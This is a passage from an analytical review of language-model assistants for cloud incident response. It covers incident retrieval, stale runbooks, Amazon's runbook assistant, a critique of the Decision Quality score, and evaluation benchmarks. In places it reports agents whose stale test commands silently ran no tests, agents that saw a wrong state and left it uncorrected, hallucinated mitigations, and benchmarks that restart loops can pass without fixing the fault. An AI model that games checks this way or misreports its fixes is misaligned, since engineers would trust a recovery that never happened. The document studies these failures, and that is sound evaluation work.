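similarity = 1 / (1 + *d*) × e^(−0.3 × *t*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two incidents' lists of numbers and *t* is the time between the incidents. If *t* is in days, an incident from ten days ago counts about a twentieth as much as an equally similar one from today. The researchers produced the lists with a small embedding model they had trained on the email service's own incidents. When they used a general-purpose model from OpenAI instead, the score fell from 0.766 to 0.257.

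Even good retrieval compares only descriptions, and incidents with similar descriptions can have different causes. A nearly full connection pool and failing logins would match last spring's leak and a slow database equally well. Yang and colleagues describe an AI training job that stopped with an error suggesting a broken graphics processor. A restart cleared the error, but it returned once training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between two versions of the driver software, and the hardware was fine. Incidents with the same kind of cause can also have different descriptions. In ten such incidents, the researchers found about five to eight clearly different descriptions, so a search for similar text can miss the one past incident that would have helped.

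The cause of a similar past incident is therefore a hypothesis to test. TSGuard, a diagnostic system that Yang and colleagues built, retrieves the five most similar incidents, has the model pick at most two, and runs the diagnostic scripts that engineers have assigned to their causes. If the results confirm neither cause, it works through a tree of 97 known causes, testing the most likely branches first. If that also fails, the model proposes new causes based on the results so far. On 208 incidents that the system had not seen, past incidents alone led to the right cause in 51%. Adding the tree raised this to 84%, and having the model propose new causes raised it to 86%.

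The researchers then removed some causes from the tree. Accuracy on two simple faults fell only slightly, to between 75% and 94%, but on a mismatch between the software versions of a machine and its host, it fell from 42.5% to zero. The tests used GPT-4o, an old model. A current model would probably work out more of the removed causes, but it would still have to be told what mlx5_1 is for. TSGuard only diagnoses faults, because its makers consider it too risky to let a language model mitigate them unsupervised.

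### Runbooks and stale steps

A runbook can supply the command itself. This matters most at companies that deploy through their own tools, because a model cannot have learned a private tool's syntax from public text. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for operators of big-data platforms. The assistant prioritizes procedures that operators have validated over every other source. It searches these procedures by their problem descriptions and retrieves the whole record, including the steps that resolve the problem. Searching this way makes sense because an alert is usually closer to a description of a problem than to a fix.

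Retrieval that ranks runbooks by how closely they match a query doesn't check whether they are still correct. If auth-service moved to Kubernetes last year and nobody updated its runbook, the old page may still be the closest match to "auth-service rollback". The model then copies a command for a system that no longer exists, and the command looks reliable because it is so exact.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), on a deployed system for maintaining documentation, notes that retrieval from stale documents gets worse without any visible sign. Code analysis tools cannot find the problem either, because the mismatch is between the system's behaviour and its written description. Chen and colleagues give a mild example from Microsoft, where a new table of errors appeared on a dashboard before anyone added it to the troubleshooting guide, so engineers who followed the guide missed a useful shortcut.

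A stale command may also fail without anyone noticing. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a project whose instructions contained an outdated command for running its tests. In 64 of 80 runs, the command failed at least once to run any tests, and the agent's software did not flag an error. The agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the computer reported that program's success. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, because they then ran the tests another way. An engineer who uses a stale command to confirm a rollback may not think to check another way, and would then believe that logins have recovered.

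Giving the model newer documentation may not be enough. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that had learned an outdated way of using a tool earlier in the same conversation. With complete, current documentation available, they succeeded only 46% of the time, because many copied what they had done before. An instruction at the start of the conversation to check the documentation lowered success to 29%. Placing the documentation itself next to the request raised it to 99%.

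That solution works only if the documentation contains the answer. When it did not, the most useful instruction was to read back the system's state after each change and correct any mismatch, which raised success from 23% to 69%. In most of the remaining failures, the agent had seen that the state was wrong but had not corrected it. For auth-service, these results are a reason to put the current deployment record beside the question and to have the engineer check which version the servers report after the rollback.

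### Amazon's runbook assistant

Amazon has tried to keep a runbook current by having a model correct it after each incident. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* describes the system, which one team of eight on-call engineers used for 17 weeks. When a ticket opens, the model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) must first search the runbook, and it receives the five best passages. It can then use other tools, such as log search. It posts its first comment on the ticket after a median of 36 seconds. The comment's template has fields for a root cause, a confidence level, recommended actions and a way to verify that they worked. The model must also state whether each piece of information came from logs, the runbook or a past ticket.

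The engineer then resolves the incident. In the second half of the study, closing the ticket triggered a model to compare the first comment with what the engineer had done. It treated any difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested an edit. Engineers could turn the suggestion into a change request, which a colleague had to review.

The review was necessary because one suggestion was to check a log file that did not exist for this service. The model had generalized from another service's runbook. The advice during incidents had similar weaknesses. When an internal library caused a failure that no document covered, the search returned an unhelpful, loosely related page about dependencies. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing page. The team also recommends not showing the model its own old comments, because it tends to repeat mistakes in them.

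The paper's figures don't show much improvement from the corrections. It reports a total of 28 runbook changes, but its weekly counts add up to 28 in the eight weeks before the model began to suggest edits and another 21 in the nine weeks after. Tickets rose from 77 in the first period to 155 in the second, so the team made fewer changes per ticket with the suggestions than without them. The paper notes that updates became rarer in the busiest weeks, so the team may have been too busy to write them. According to the same weekly figures, alarm tickets took an average of 4.2 days to resolve in the first period and 4.7 in the second. The engineers still liked the system and wanted to keep it.

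The system has no way of finding and removing obsolete steps. Over the study, the runbook and its design documents grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. Each added command is accurate when an engineer approves it but will eventually become outdated, and the search will keep retrieving it. Some engineers suggested having the model regularly compare the runbook with how the system currently behaves.

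### Whether splitting the task makes advice specific

Drammeh gives a different explanation for specific advice. In a 348-trial experiment, three consecutive prompts (for diagnosis, planning and risk) produced far more specific advice about auth-service than a single prompt did, which Drammeh attributes mainly to splitting the task. But the prompts printed in the paper also differ in other ways.

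| | Single prompt | Three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Request for detail | Actions "with specific commands" | Specific commands, with `kubectl` as an example, version numbers and configuration parameters, followed by an instruction to be concrete |
| Version 2.3.0 | Absent | In the third prompt, as the previous stable version |
| Setting | Not stated | Production, at peak traffic |

The three-prompt version therefore had more context and a firmer request for detail, and either could have made the advice more specific. The printed answer to the second prompt already recommends returning to 2.3.0, a number that first appears in the third prompt. Either the model extrapolated it from the pattern, or the model received it in some way that the printed prompts do not show.

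A fair test would separately vary the number of prompts (one or three), whether they include 2.3.0, and whether the request is the weaker or the firmer one, giving eight combinations. The most informative would be a single prompt that includes 2.3.0 and the full list of required details. If it produced advice as specific as the three prompts did, splitting the task would not have made the advice more specific.

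Other experiments suggest that splitting the work helps a little at most. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the diagnostic data in a separate call, without giving it new information, the score rose from 0.689 to 0.766. Pei and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 35.5% accuracy for a single agent to 64.0% for several agents with written procedures, but they added the agents and the procedures at the same time. In *Mind the Gap*, a system of several agents won 65% of comparisons with plain retrieval from the same documents and lost 31%, but the two systems also searched those documents differently.

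When Bi and colleagues gave every method the same information, the single call outperformed all five published systems they tested, several of which divide the work among specialized roles. The best of the five, their version of Pei and colleagues' system, reached 53%, and the single call reached 65%. This counts against the idea that splitting the work is enough by itself. However, the experiment measured whether the diagnosis was right rather than how specific the advice was, and the published systems also restrict what the model may look at.

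Splitting the request probably matters more for a very small model like Drammeh's, which has about a billion parameters and may fail to follow all of a long request. But splitting cannot supply a version number that is missing from all the prompts. An engineer who gets a vague answer should first paste in the deployment history and ask for the exact command.

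## The Decision Quality score

Drammeh compared one prompt with three using a new score, Decision Quality (DQ). Measures of text similarity can rate an answer highly for its wording even if an engineer could do nothing with it, so Drammeh designed DQ to show whether someone could act on the answer immediately. A program calculates the score, so even a large experiment doesn't need engineers to read the answers, but poor scoring rules would make the results unreliable.

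### How the score works

DQ is a weighted sum of three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

DQ = 0.40 × validity + 0.30 × specificity + 0.30 × correctness

Validity means that the action is technically feasible. Every output in the experiment got 1 for it.

The program scores specificity by searching the text for patterns that indicate exact details, such as version numbers and commands, and assigns one of four levels. "Investigate recent changes" gets 0, the lowest level. "Rollback recent deployment", which the paper classes as generic, gets about a third. "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" gets 1.

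Correctness measures the word overlap between an action and the recorded solution, which is to return to 2.3.0 and check the connection pool's configuration. It does not account for what the words mean together. For example, "Never rollback auth-service" and "Rollback auth-service" share the same words with the solution.

Drammeh counts an answer as actionable if its DQ is above 0.5. Since validity was always 1, every answer started at 0.40 and needed only another 0.10 to pass. Specificity and correctness have a weight of 0.30 each, so an answer passed if those two scores added up to more than one third, out of a possible 2.

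### What the experiment found

The experiment used one incident, the failed deployment of auth-service, and one model, TinyLlama. Drammeh chose this very small model so that the trials would be easy to repeat on an ordinary computer. Of the 348 trials, 116 used the single prompt and 116 used the three-prompt sequence. The other 116 represented an engineer working without a model. No engineer took part in these, and Drammeh simulated the times from practitioners' estimates, so only 232 trials provide evidence about advice.

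| Average over 116 trials | One prompt | Three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.007 | 0.557 |
| Correctness | 0.003 | 0.417 |
| DQ | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Share of answers above 0.5 | 1.7% | 100% |

The totals match the formula. The one-prompt version scores 0.403 (0.40 + 0.0021 + 0.0009), and the three-prompt version scores 0.692 (0.40 + 0.1671 + 0.1251). Both took about 40 seconds.

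In the paper's example, the single prompt produced "Investigate recent changes" and "Review system metrics", which scored a DQ of 0.400. The three prompts produced "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo", followed by instructions to check the connection pool's `max_connections` setting and watch the error rate for five minutes.

An engineer would prefer the second answer, but it is not quite ready to run. Its command doesn't name a deployment, and it would restore the previous version, which may not be 2.3.0. The engineer would also have to find the pool's setting and work out the right value. Under the paper's printed rules, the answer's correctness is 0.333, but the paper lists it as 0.42. Using 0.333 would lower the answer's DQ to 0.667, which is still well above the passing threshold.

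Drammeh's abstract reports an 80-fold improvement in specificity and a 140-fold improvement in correctness. These ratios are so large because the single-prompt answers scored almost zero. All 116 of them together earned about 0.35 for correctness, less than one typical three-prompt answer. If just one more had been as good as the three-prompt answers, the 140-fold improvement would have been about 60-fold. The 1.7% figure comes from two answers out of 116.

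The paper's suggestion that splitting the task prevents timeouts has a similar problem. One single-prompt trial timed out, after 4,009 seconds, and no three-prompt trial did. If every trial has a 1 in 116 chance of timing out, whether or not the task is split, 116 trials will include no timeouts more than a third of the time.

### Wrong advice with a high score

The scoring rules are simple enough to try on other advice. The table applies them to five single actions.

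| Advice | What is wrong with it | Specificity | Correctness | DQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate recent changes | Says almost nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rollback recent deployment | Names no service or version | About 0.33 | 0.25 | About 0.57 |
| Rollback payment-service to v1.0.0 | Wrong service, wrong version | 1 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| Rollback auth-service to v2.4.0 | This is the version that broke logins | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
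| Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 | Nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

An engineer who followed the third line would replace a working payment service with an old version while logins kept failing. Yet the advice scores 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.075 = 0.775, above the three-prompt average of 0.692. It gets full marks for specificity because it includes an exact version number, and some credit for correctness because the recorded solution is also a rollback.

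The fourth line is perhaps worse because its error is easy to miss. It differs from the right answer by one digit and gets the same score. An engineer who followed it would redeploy the version already running, see no improvement, and perhaps conclude that the deployment had not caused the incident.

"Rollback recent deployment" passes too, although the engineer would still have to find out which service to roll back and to which version. The threshold therefore does not even separate specific advice from generic advice, which is what Drammeh wanted it to do.

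A stricter threshold would not fix this. An action that shares no words with the recorded solution can still score 0.70 on validity and specificity alone. A threshold above 0.70 would exclude it, but all 116 three-prompt answers would also fail.

The score also penalizes useful follow-up steps. In Drammeh's example, the rollback alone would score 0.85, but the whole answer scores only 0.692 because the two later steps contain fewer exact details and share fewer words with the solution. A model could raise its DQ by leaving out the instruction to watch the error rate, even though watching it is how the engineer would learn whether the rollback had worked.

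Drammeh acknowledges part of the problem in the paper's list of limitations, which notes that an answer can match the right keywords and still be unsuitable, for example if it recommends a rollback at peak traffic without moving users over gradually. This is a fair warning about using a sound remedy at a bad time, but it doesn't cover rolling back the payment service, which would be wrong at any time.

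The paper also proposes showing DQ to engineers as a confidence score and passing an incident to a person when DQ falls below 0.5. This can't work as described, because correctness compares the advice with the recorded solution, which nobody has during an incident. The other two components are validity, which never varied in the experiment, and specificity, for which an invented version number gets full marks.

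### One prompt against three

The comparison would be confounded even if the score measured decision quality perfectly, because the three-prompt version gives more context about the details that the specificity rule checks for, and asks for them more firmly. Some of the rise from 0.007 to 0.557 may therefore show only that TinyLlama followed the fuller instructions in that version.

Drammeh calls the three prompts three agents and attributes the result to "multi-agent orchestration". But all three go to the same model, and *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a short argument for why the number of agents then makes no difference. At each step, the probabilities of the model's possible replies depend only on the current prompt and the text it has seen so far. If a single conversation supplies the same prompts and earlier text, in the same order and with the same settings,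 the probabilities are the same at every step, so the two arrangements are equally likely to produce any given transcript. The single conversation also usually takes less computation, since the model does not have to process the shared text again for each agent.

Drammeh's experiment therefore compares two ways of prompting TinyLlama. Using three prompts may well be better, but an engineer could do the same in an ordinary chat by asking three questions in a row.

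### The missing variation

All 116 three-prompt answers got the same DQ. Drammeh presents this as a main finding and argues that it would let a company make contractual promises about the quality of the advice. But the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which normally makes answers vary between runs.

Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, a word or part of a word. As Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, set out, a model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the probability of choosing it is

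p(i) = exp(z(i) / τ) / Σ exp(z(j) / τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates *j*. Suppose there are only two candidates and one scores 1 point higher than the other. At a temperature of 0.7, the model chooses the better one 81% of the time and the other 19%. An answer contains dozens of such choices. Even if the model gave the same complete answer nine times out of ten, the chance of getting it 116 times in a row would be about five in a million.

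A possible explanation is the fixed seed mentioned in the paper's limitations section. A seed is the number from which a computer derives its random choices, and a model given the same seed and prompt will normally produce the same answer word for word. If so, Drammeh in effect ran one trial 116 times, and the results don't show how often three prompts succeed. But a fixed seed should also have made the single-prompt answers identical, and two of those passed while the rest failed.

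The answers may instead have differed in ways that do not affect the score, such as the order of the sentences. With such a small model, it would be surprising if none of the 116 answers had gained or lost a version number. Comparing the answers word by word would show whether they differed.

Drammeh explains the zero variation as a "structural property of deterministic orchestration". The three prompts do run in a fixed order, but the replies can still vary. A chain of prompts may even allow more variation, since a difference in the diagnosis carries over into the plan.

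Later work has found variation in systems of this kind. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, had GPT-5.4 diagnose failed overnight tests at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. They built one version with a single agent and another that divided the work among several, and gave both the same tools and logs. Each version analysed two failures 30 times. The single agent was more consistent in its conclusions on both. It also took about 40 seconds per report, compared with 130 for the multi-agent version, and cost about half as much.

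Consistency is worth less than Drammeh's argument implies, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Jansson and colleagues make this point about their own measurements.

### Does splitting the task help better models?

Jansson and colleagues also asked six practitioners to rate the reports. The single agent's report got higher median ratings on every question for one failure, and the multi-agent report did for the other. One participant said the reports could have been in random order without anyone noticing. The study is small and concerns tests rather than live incidents. Its prompts were first written for the single agent, and nobody had independently established the causes of the two failures. But its single-agent and multi-agent versions had the same information, unlike Drammeh's.

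The closest thing to a repetition of Drammeh's experiment favours splitting the task across several calls. Freeman and colleagues gave GPT-5 an invented outage of a business-management system with six symptoms, including a full pool of 500 database connections. They requested the root cause, severity, remedy and postmortem either in a single call or in four sequential calls, each of which included the results of the earlier ones. Over 100 runs at a temperature of 0.7, a judge preferred the four-call answer in 80, saw no difference in 19 and preferred the single-call answer in one.

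The judge was GPT-5 again, and it may have scored longer answers in its own style higher. It rated accuracy, clarity and directness, not whether an engineer could carry out the remedy. All 100 runs used the same outage, so they measure how much GPT-5 varies on one problem and are little evidence about others. The result is decent evidence that four focused calls produce a better report on this outage. The gain is not comparable to a jump from 1.7% to 100%, and in many of the ties the judge found that both answers had identified the cause and given a clear plan.

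Another of their tests shows how splitting a task can do harm. To plan a software project, one call extracted the facts from the request, and a second wrote the plan from those facts without seeing the request. The split version did better than a single call in 34 runs but worse in 41, mostly because requirements such as monitoring and security had been lost. When the second call also received the original request, the split version won eight of ten runs. For an incident, this suggests repeating the alert and the deployment history in every prompt of a chain.

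Splitting seems to help more when the model is weaker without it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared single agents with orchestrated ones on data-analysis tasks, across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain tended to be larger where the single agent was weaker, with a rank correlation of −0.65 (−1 would be an exactly reversed order). With GPT-5.5, a strong model, forcing the single agent to make as many calls as the orchestrated one, or to act before answering, closed only 7–37% of the gap, so some of the gain came from the splitting itself.

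TinyLlama is among the weakest usable models, so Drammeh's experiment probably shows the effect near its largest. Drammeh expects the gap to narrow and guesses that a larger model would score about 0.60 with one prompt and 0.85 with three. If that guess is right, the larger model's average single-prompt answer would be above the threshold for actionable advice, and most of the contrast between 1.7% and 100% would disappear.

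### The planned check by engineers

No person rated any of the answers. Drammeh planned to have 10 to 15 engineers rate 50 randomly chosen trials in the first quarter of 2026, without knowing which condition each came from, and to measure how well the engineers agreed with one another and with DQ. Drammeh also planned to repeat the experiment with larger models and at least five more kinds of incident. The paper's January 2026 revision still lists all this as future work, and neither the rating study nor a replication by anyone else appears to have come out by December 2026.

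The rating study would be welcome, but its sample could not reveal the score's main fault. Nearly all the model's answers have one of two scores, about 0.40 for vague advice and 0.692 for the rollback. Engineers will surely prefer the rollback, so their ratings will agree with DQ under almost any scoring rules. To test the rules, the engineers would need to rate answers that are exact but wrong, such as the rollback of the payment service.

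They would also need to know the system well, as *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) shows. The paper evaluates ARGUS, an assistant for Kubernetes incidents, on ten deliberately caused faults. Two people rated the assistant's reports for correctness, evidence and actionability, and gave the same mark in 83% of cases. A practising on-call engineer then settled the disagreements and also lowered several marks on which both raters had agreed.

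One of those concerned a deployment that failed because its container image, the packaged program, did not exist. ARGUS diagnosed this correctly and suggested a command to look up the image in Amazon's registry. Both raters marked the fix as fully actionable. The engineer marked it down to the lowest level because the image came from Docker Hub, a different registry. A pattern-matching program would presumably have made the same mistake as the raters, since the suggestion contained a real command.

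### Making correctness a condition

In a weighted sum, a good mark on one part makes up for a bad mark on another. This is reasonable when the parts are substitutes, as when a tenant accepts a smaller flat for a lower rent. It makes no sense for a command that will change a live system. If the command names the wrong service, an exact version number doesn't compensate for the error and makes it easier to carry out.

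The simplest fix is to give marks for specificity only if the answer is correct. An answer with the wrong action, service or version gets 0. Both rollbacks to the wrong version in the table would then get 0, while "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" would keep full marks. Google similarly requires its agents' mitigations to match the recorded ones exactly. The scoring has to accept other remedies that would also have worked, such as switching off the feature that leaks connections, so somebody who knows the system has to list them.

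Validity also needs to be a real test. It is always 1, so it adds 0.40 to every score and doesn't help distinguish between answers. Removing it and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1 gives an average of 0.49 for the three-prompt answers and 0.005 for the single-prompt answers. A useful validity check would test whether the command runs on this system and whether its preconditions hold, for example that 2.3.0 can still read the stored data.

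Some evaluations avoid the problem by reporting the parts separately. Senja and colleagues report that seven of ten fixes were fully actionable, one partly and two not at all, and that no diagnosis got the lowest mark for correctness. One of the two failed fixes had the wrong registry, and the other listed general connection checks without commands. An average over all three criteria would have looked excellent and hidden that all the failures were in the advice about what to do.

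*Diviner* (2026), about a diagnostic agent for large-scale infrastructure, also reports its results separately. The agent found the exact root cause in 45% of the investigations that engineers had reviewed and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Its average groundedness score, which measures how well the evidence supports each step, was 80%. The mean of the three is 62%, which would be of little use to an engineer. The separate figures show that an investigation can be well supported by evidence and still miss the cause. An answer that only restates the symptoms or names the affected component gets no credit for finding the exact root cause.

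A more careful scoring method still loses information if it ends in an average. *GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist developed with eight experienced operations engineers. Its yes-or-no questions cover evidence, feasibility, precision and the order of the reasoning, and it severely penalizes vague instructions such as "improve monitoring". Two language models apply the checklist with a verified reference report for comparison. This is a much better measure than word overlap. But on one set of faults, the two models gave the same system's reports 1.8 and 5.0 out of 5 for evidence. The final score is the mean of the four parts, so it hides both the low mark and the disagreement.

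Even if a score requires correctness, it gives useless and harmful answers the same mark if its minimum is 0. "Investigate recent changes" wastes a few seconds of the engineer's time, whereas rolling back the payment service could cause a second outage. A score could instead give the right command 1 point, a vague answer 0, and a wrong command minus *k* points, where *k* is the harm of a wrong command relative to the benefit of a right one. If a fraction *p* of a model's exact commands are right, they average *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points, which is better than a vague answer only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). For example, if a wrong command does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model's exact commands are better on average than vague answers only if more than 80% of them are right.

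## Comparing advice with what fixed the incident

Once an incident is over, the team usually knows what ended it, and researchers can compare a model's advice with that fix. They can compute how similar the advice is to a written description of the fix, as the correctness part of Decision Quality crudely does. They can ask an expert, or the engineer who owned the incident, to grade the advice. They can also carry out the advised actions in a simulated system and see whether it recovers.

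### Text similarity

Researchers developed BLEU for machine translation. It counts how many of the words in a generated text also occur in a reference text, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. It does not recognize synonyms, so "revert the release" scores 0 against the reference "roll back the deployment".

BERTScore handles such cases better. It uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs each word with the closest word in the other text and averages how close the pairs are.

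*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on 950 incident reports published by engineers at Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The researchers removed sentences that revealed the cause or the remedy, had GPT-4.1 summarize the rest, and then asked eight models to predict the root cause and the mitigation.

For mitigations, no model averaged more than 0.9 out of 100 on BLEU for any of the five providers, but the same answers averaged 71 to 80 on BERTScore. Neither score measures how often the advice was right. BERTScore is probably high even for bad answers because any two texts about cloud outages use similar words in similar contexts.

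One of the incidents shows how a useless answer can do well when compared with the actual fix. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to their support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. Google's engineers switched off attachments and rolled back the change. The model gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database". It predicted that engineers had resolved the incident by identifying the root cause, implementing a fix, keeping users informed and holding a postmortem, which would describe almost any incident.

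Tran and colleagues present this as a failed prediction with high scores, but print no scores for it. One of their other measures, ROUGE-L, is easy to work out by hand. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

where *L* is the length of that series and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts. Google's recorded mitigation has 17 words, the model's has 31, and they share seven in order: "the", "incident", "was", "by", "the", "file" and "and". The score is 100 × 14 / 48, or about 29. No model averaged more than 11.5 on mitigations for any provider, so this answer is far above average.

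Suppose a model had given the good advice "Revert the last load balancer change". This answer shares only "the" and "change" with the recorded mitigation and scores 17. Plain BLEU gives both answers 0 because neither shares four consecutive words with the record.

The predicted cause scores well for a related reason. Engineers often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the fault. The summary already describes A, so the model can repeat that half correctly and guess B.

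The researchers also tested whether adding past incidents to the prompt helps. They set aside 70% of the reports as examples and, for each remaining incident, gave the model the five most similar ones. GPT-4.1's average BERTScore for mitigations rose from 78.4 to 80.8 for Azure, from 77.6 to 79.6 for Google Cloud and from 76.9 to 80.3 for GitHub. Scores for root causes rose by about one point at most. BLEU scores changed erratically, doubling for GitHub's mitigations but falling to 0 for Google Cloud's.

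Tran and colleagues conclude that past incidents help a model more with mitigations than with causes, which is plausible because a few remedies recur constantly. But a model that has just read five GitHub reports will also write more like GitHub's engineers, which raises its similarity score even if the advice is no better. Chen and colleagues' RCACopilot had a comparable problem, because past incidents also showed the model which labels Microsoft's engineers used. Only a person who reads the answers can tell whether the advice itself improved, and the hand grading in *CloudIR-Bench* appears to cover only answers written without past incidents.

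### Grading by experts

For that grading, the researchers picked 25 incidents from each provider and read three models' predictions for each incident, 375 mitigations in total. The table compares their judgements with the similarity scores, averaged here over the five providers.

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | Correct mitigations, out of 125 | Of these, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 77.8 | 49 | 5 |
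| Qwen3-32B | 0.3 | 78.0 | 28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.2 | 76.0 | 20 | 1 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B score equally well on BERTScore, although GPT-4.1 was right nearly twice as often. Ranking the three models by BLEU gives the correct order, but with only three models this could happen by chance.

Of the 375 mitigations, 97 were correct. Only eight of those matched the recorded mitigation precisely, while 82 had the right idea but lacked details and seven contained factual errors. An engineer could therefore have carried out perhaps one answer in 50 without looking anything up. The graders classed 177 of the 278 incorrect mitigations as hallucinations, meaning they contained made-up facts, and 29 as reasoning errors. The model declined to make a prediction in only six of the 278.

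These results are a poor guide to what an engineer would get today. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, the other two are fairly small models that anyone can download, and all three trail the best models of late 2026 by a wide margin. The models also had only the text of a report, without live telemetry or a list of recent changes. Nothing in the file-upload report pointed to the load balancer, so an experienced engineer with the same text could not have identified it either. The share of hallucinations is high partly because the models were asked for facts they could not have worked out from the report.

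The graders did not work on the systems involved, and they compared each prediction with a public report, which contains only what the company chose to disclose. They could not tell whether a suggested remedy that nobody had tried would have worked.

### Grading by the incident's owners

The engineer who resolved an incident is in a better position to judge the advice. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, asked such engineers at Microsoft to score suggestions for correctness and readability. This was the first large study of language models' advice on incidents. It covered 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services and used versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, most of them fine-tuned on Microsoft's past incidents. Each model received the incident's title and summary from when it was opened. The paper treats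 the engineers' ratings as evidence that the approach works and has potential. The models are now several generations old, so the ratings are of historical interest, but the reasons for collecting them still apply.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that a similarity score compares a suggestion with one reference, and a correct and relevant suggestion may look completely different from it. The references can also be poor. Recorded mitigations averaged 12 tokens, and the researchers had to discard 220 of the 2,000 in their test set because they contained no useful information. In the paper's sample incident, a customer could not connect a virtual machine to a workspace. The recorded mitigation was to open a task for better documentation, so a model that told the customer how to make the connection work would have scored badly. The researchers conclude that BLEU is useful for comparing models,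 but that experts have to judge how good the suggestions are.

An owner can recognize another fix that would have worked, and can spot a command that names the wrong registry, as the on-call engineer did in Senja and colleagues' study of ARGUS. But owners have little time and grade with hindsight. Someone who already knows that the cause was a connection leak will find "check the connection pool" more helpful than it would have been during the incident. A correctness score also doesn't show whether the owner could have carried out the suggestion as written.

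Language models can do some of the grading if they are given the right answer. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare diagnoses with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a diagnosis identified the component where the fault began rather than one it later affected. On 100 diagnoses, Sonnet's verdict agreed with a human expert's in 95% of cases, and GPT-5.4's agreed in 85%. This works for diagnoses in a test system, where the researchers know the cause because they introduced the fault themselves. Judging a remedy is harder because several may work, and the expert or model still has to predict what each would do.

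### Scoring the answer and the evidence separately

Similarity scores and grades of the final text cannot show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore score the diagnosis and the evidence behind it separately in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They caused 754 faults in two test applications and recorded how each system responded to a large set of diagnostic queries. Models choose their own queries and receive the recorded responses, so every model gets the same response to the same query, which would not be true of a live system.

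The answer counts as correct if the model identifies both the faulty component and the type of fault. For the evidence, annotators listed the facts that would establish each diagnosis. In one case, a service gets no traffic to its servers because it looks for servers with a label that they do not have. The model has to establish

*M*₁ and [*M*₄ or (*M*₂ and *M*₃)]

where *M*₁ is that the service has no servers behind it, *M*₂ is the label it looks for, *M*₃ is the label the servers have, and *M*₄ is a configuration file that contains both labels. A model that finds only *M*₁ and *M*₂ has done half of the second part, so its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Its evidence is still incomplete, since it has never seen the label that does not match.

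GPT-5 made a correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on both applications, but its evidence was complete in only about 40%. In 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other, it was right without complete evidence. Wrong diagnoses with complete evidence were rare. The annotators might have overlooked other valid ways to reach an answer, so the researchers checked 100 correct but incomplete investigations from three models. Only five had reached the answer in another valid way. In 73, the model had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed between causes without enough evidence to tell them apart.

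When advice leaves out a fact, it is often the one the engineer needs. In one case, a login service was configured to reach its database on port 34001. The model correctly concluded from refused connections that the port was wrong, but it never checked which port the database was using (3306). The diagnosis gets full marks, but any fix based on the investigation would have to omit the new port or guess it. An engineer could not carry out "correct the database port", and a guess of 3306 would have been right only because that is the usual port for this kind of database.

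The program around the model also affects how much evidence the model collects. On the larger application, with both agents using GLM-5.1, a standard agent collected complete evidence in 38% of cases and the coding agent Codex in 81%. The share of correct diagnoses rose much less, from 55% to 67%, so comparing only the answers would have missed most of the improvement.

Cloud-OpsBench ends with the diagnosis, so it does not measure whether a model can choose a remedy, which is a separate skill. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites results from another benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

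### Simulated systems

Researchers test remedies on a running copy of an application, such as an online shop. They send it artificial traffic, introduce a fault, and have a model try to fix it. Any action that restores the service can count as a success, so the result depends on how the test defines recovery rather than on one recorded remedy or a grader's prediction.

Early benchmarks defined mitigation loosely. Jha and colleagues' *ITBench* (2025) counted an incident as mitigated when its alert cleared, and agents resolved only 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. Fu and colleagues describe how AIOpsLab (2025) required only that every service be running afterwards. Customers may still be getting errors in either case. Clark and colleagues note that a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems without repairing the fault.

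SREGym is a benchmark of 90 problems that counts a repair as successful only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The agent first submits a diagnosis in plain language and then makes the repair. Agents using models from spring 2026 repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the faults. They did much worse on kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as a disk that sometimes returns read errors. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new kinds.

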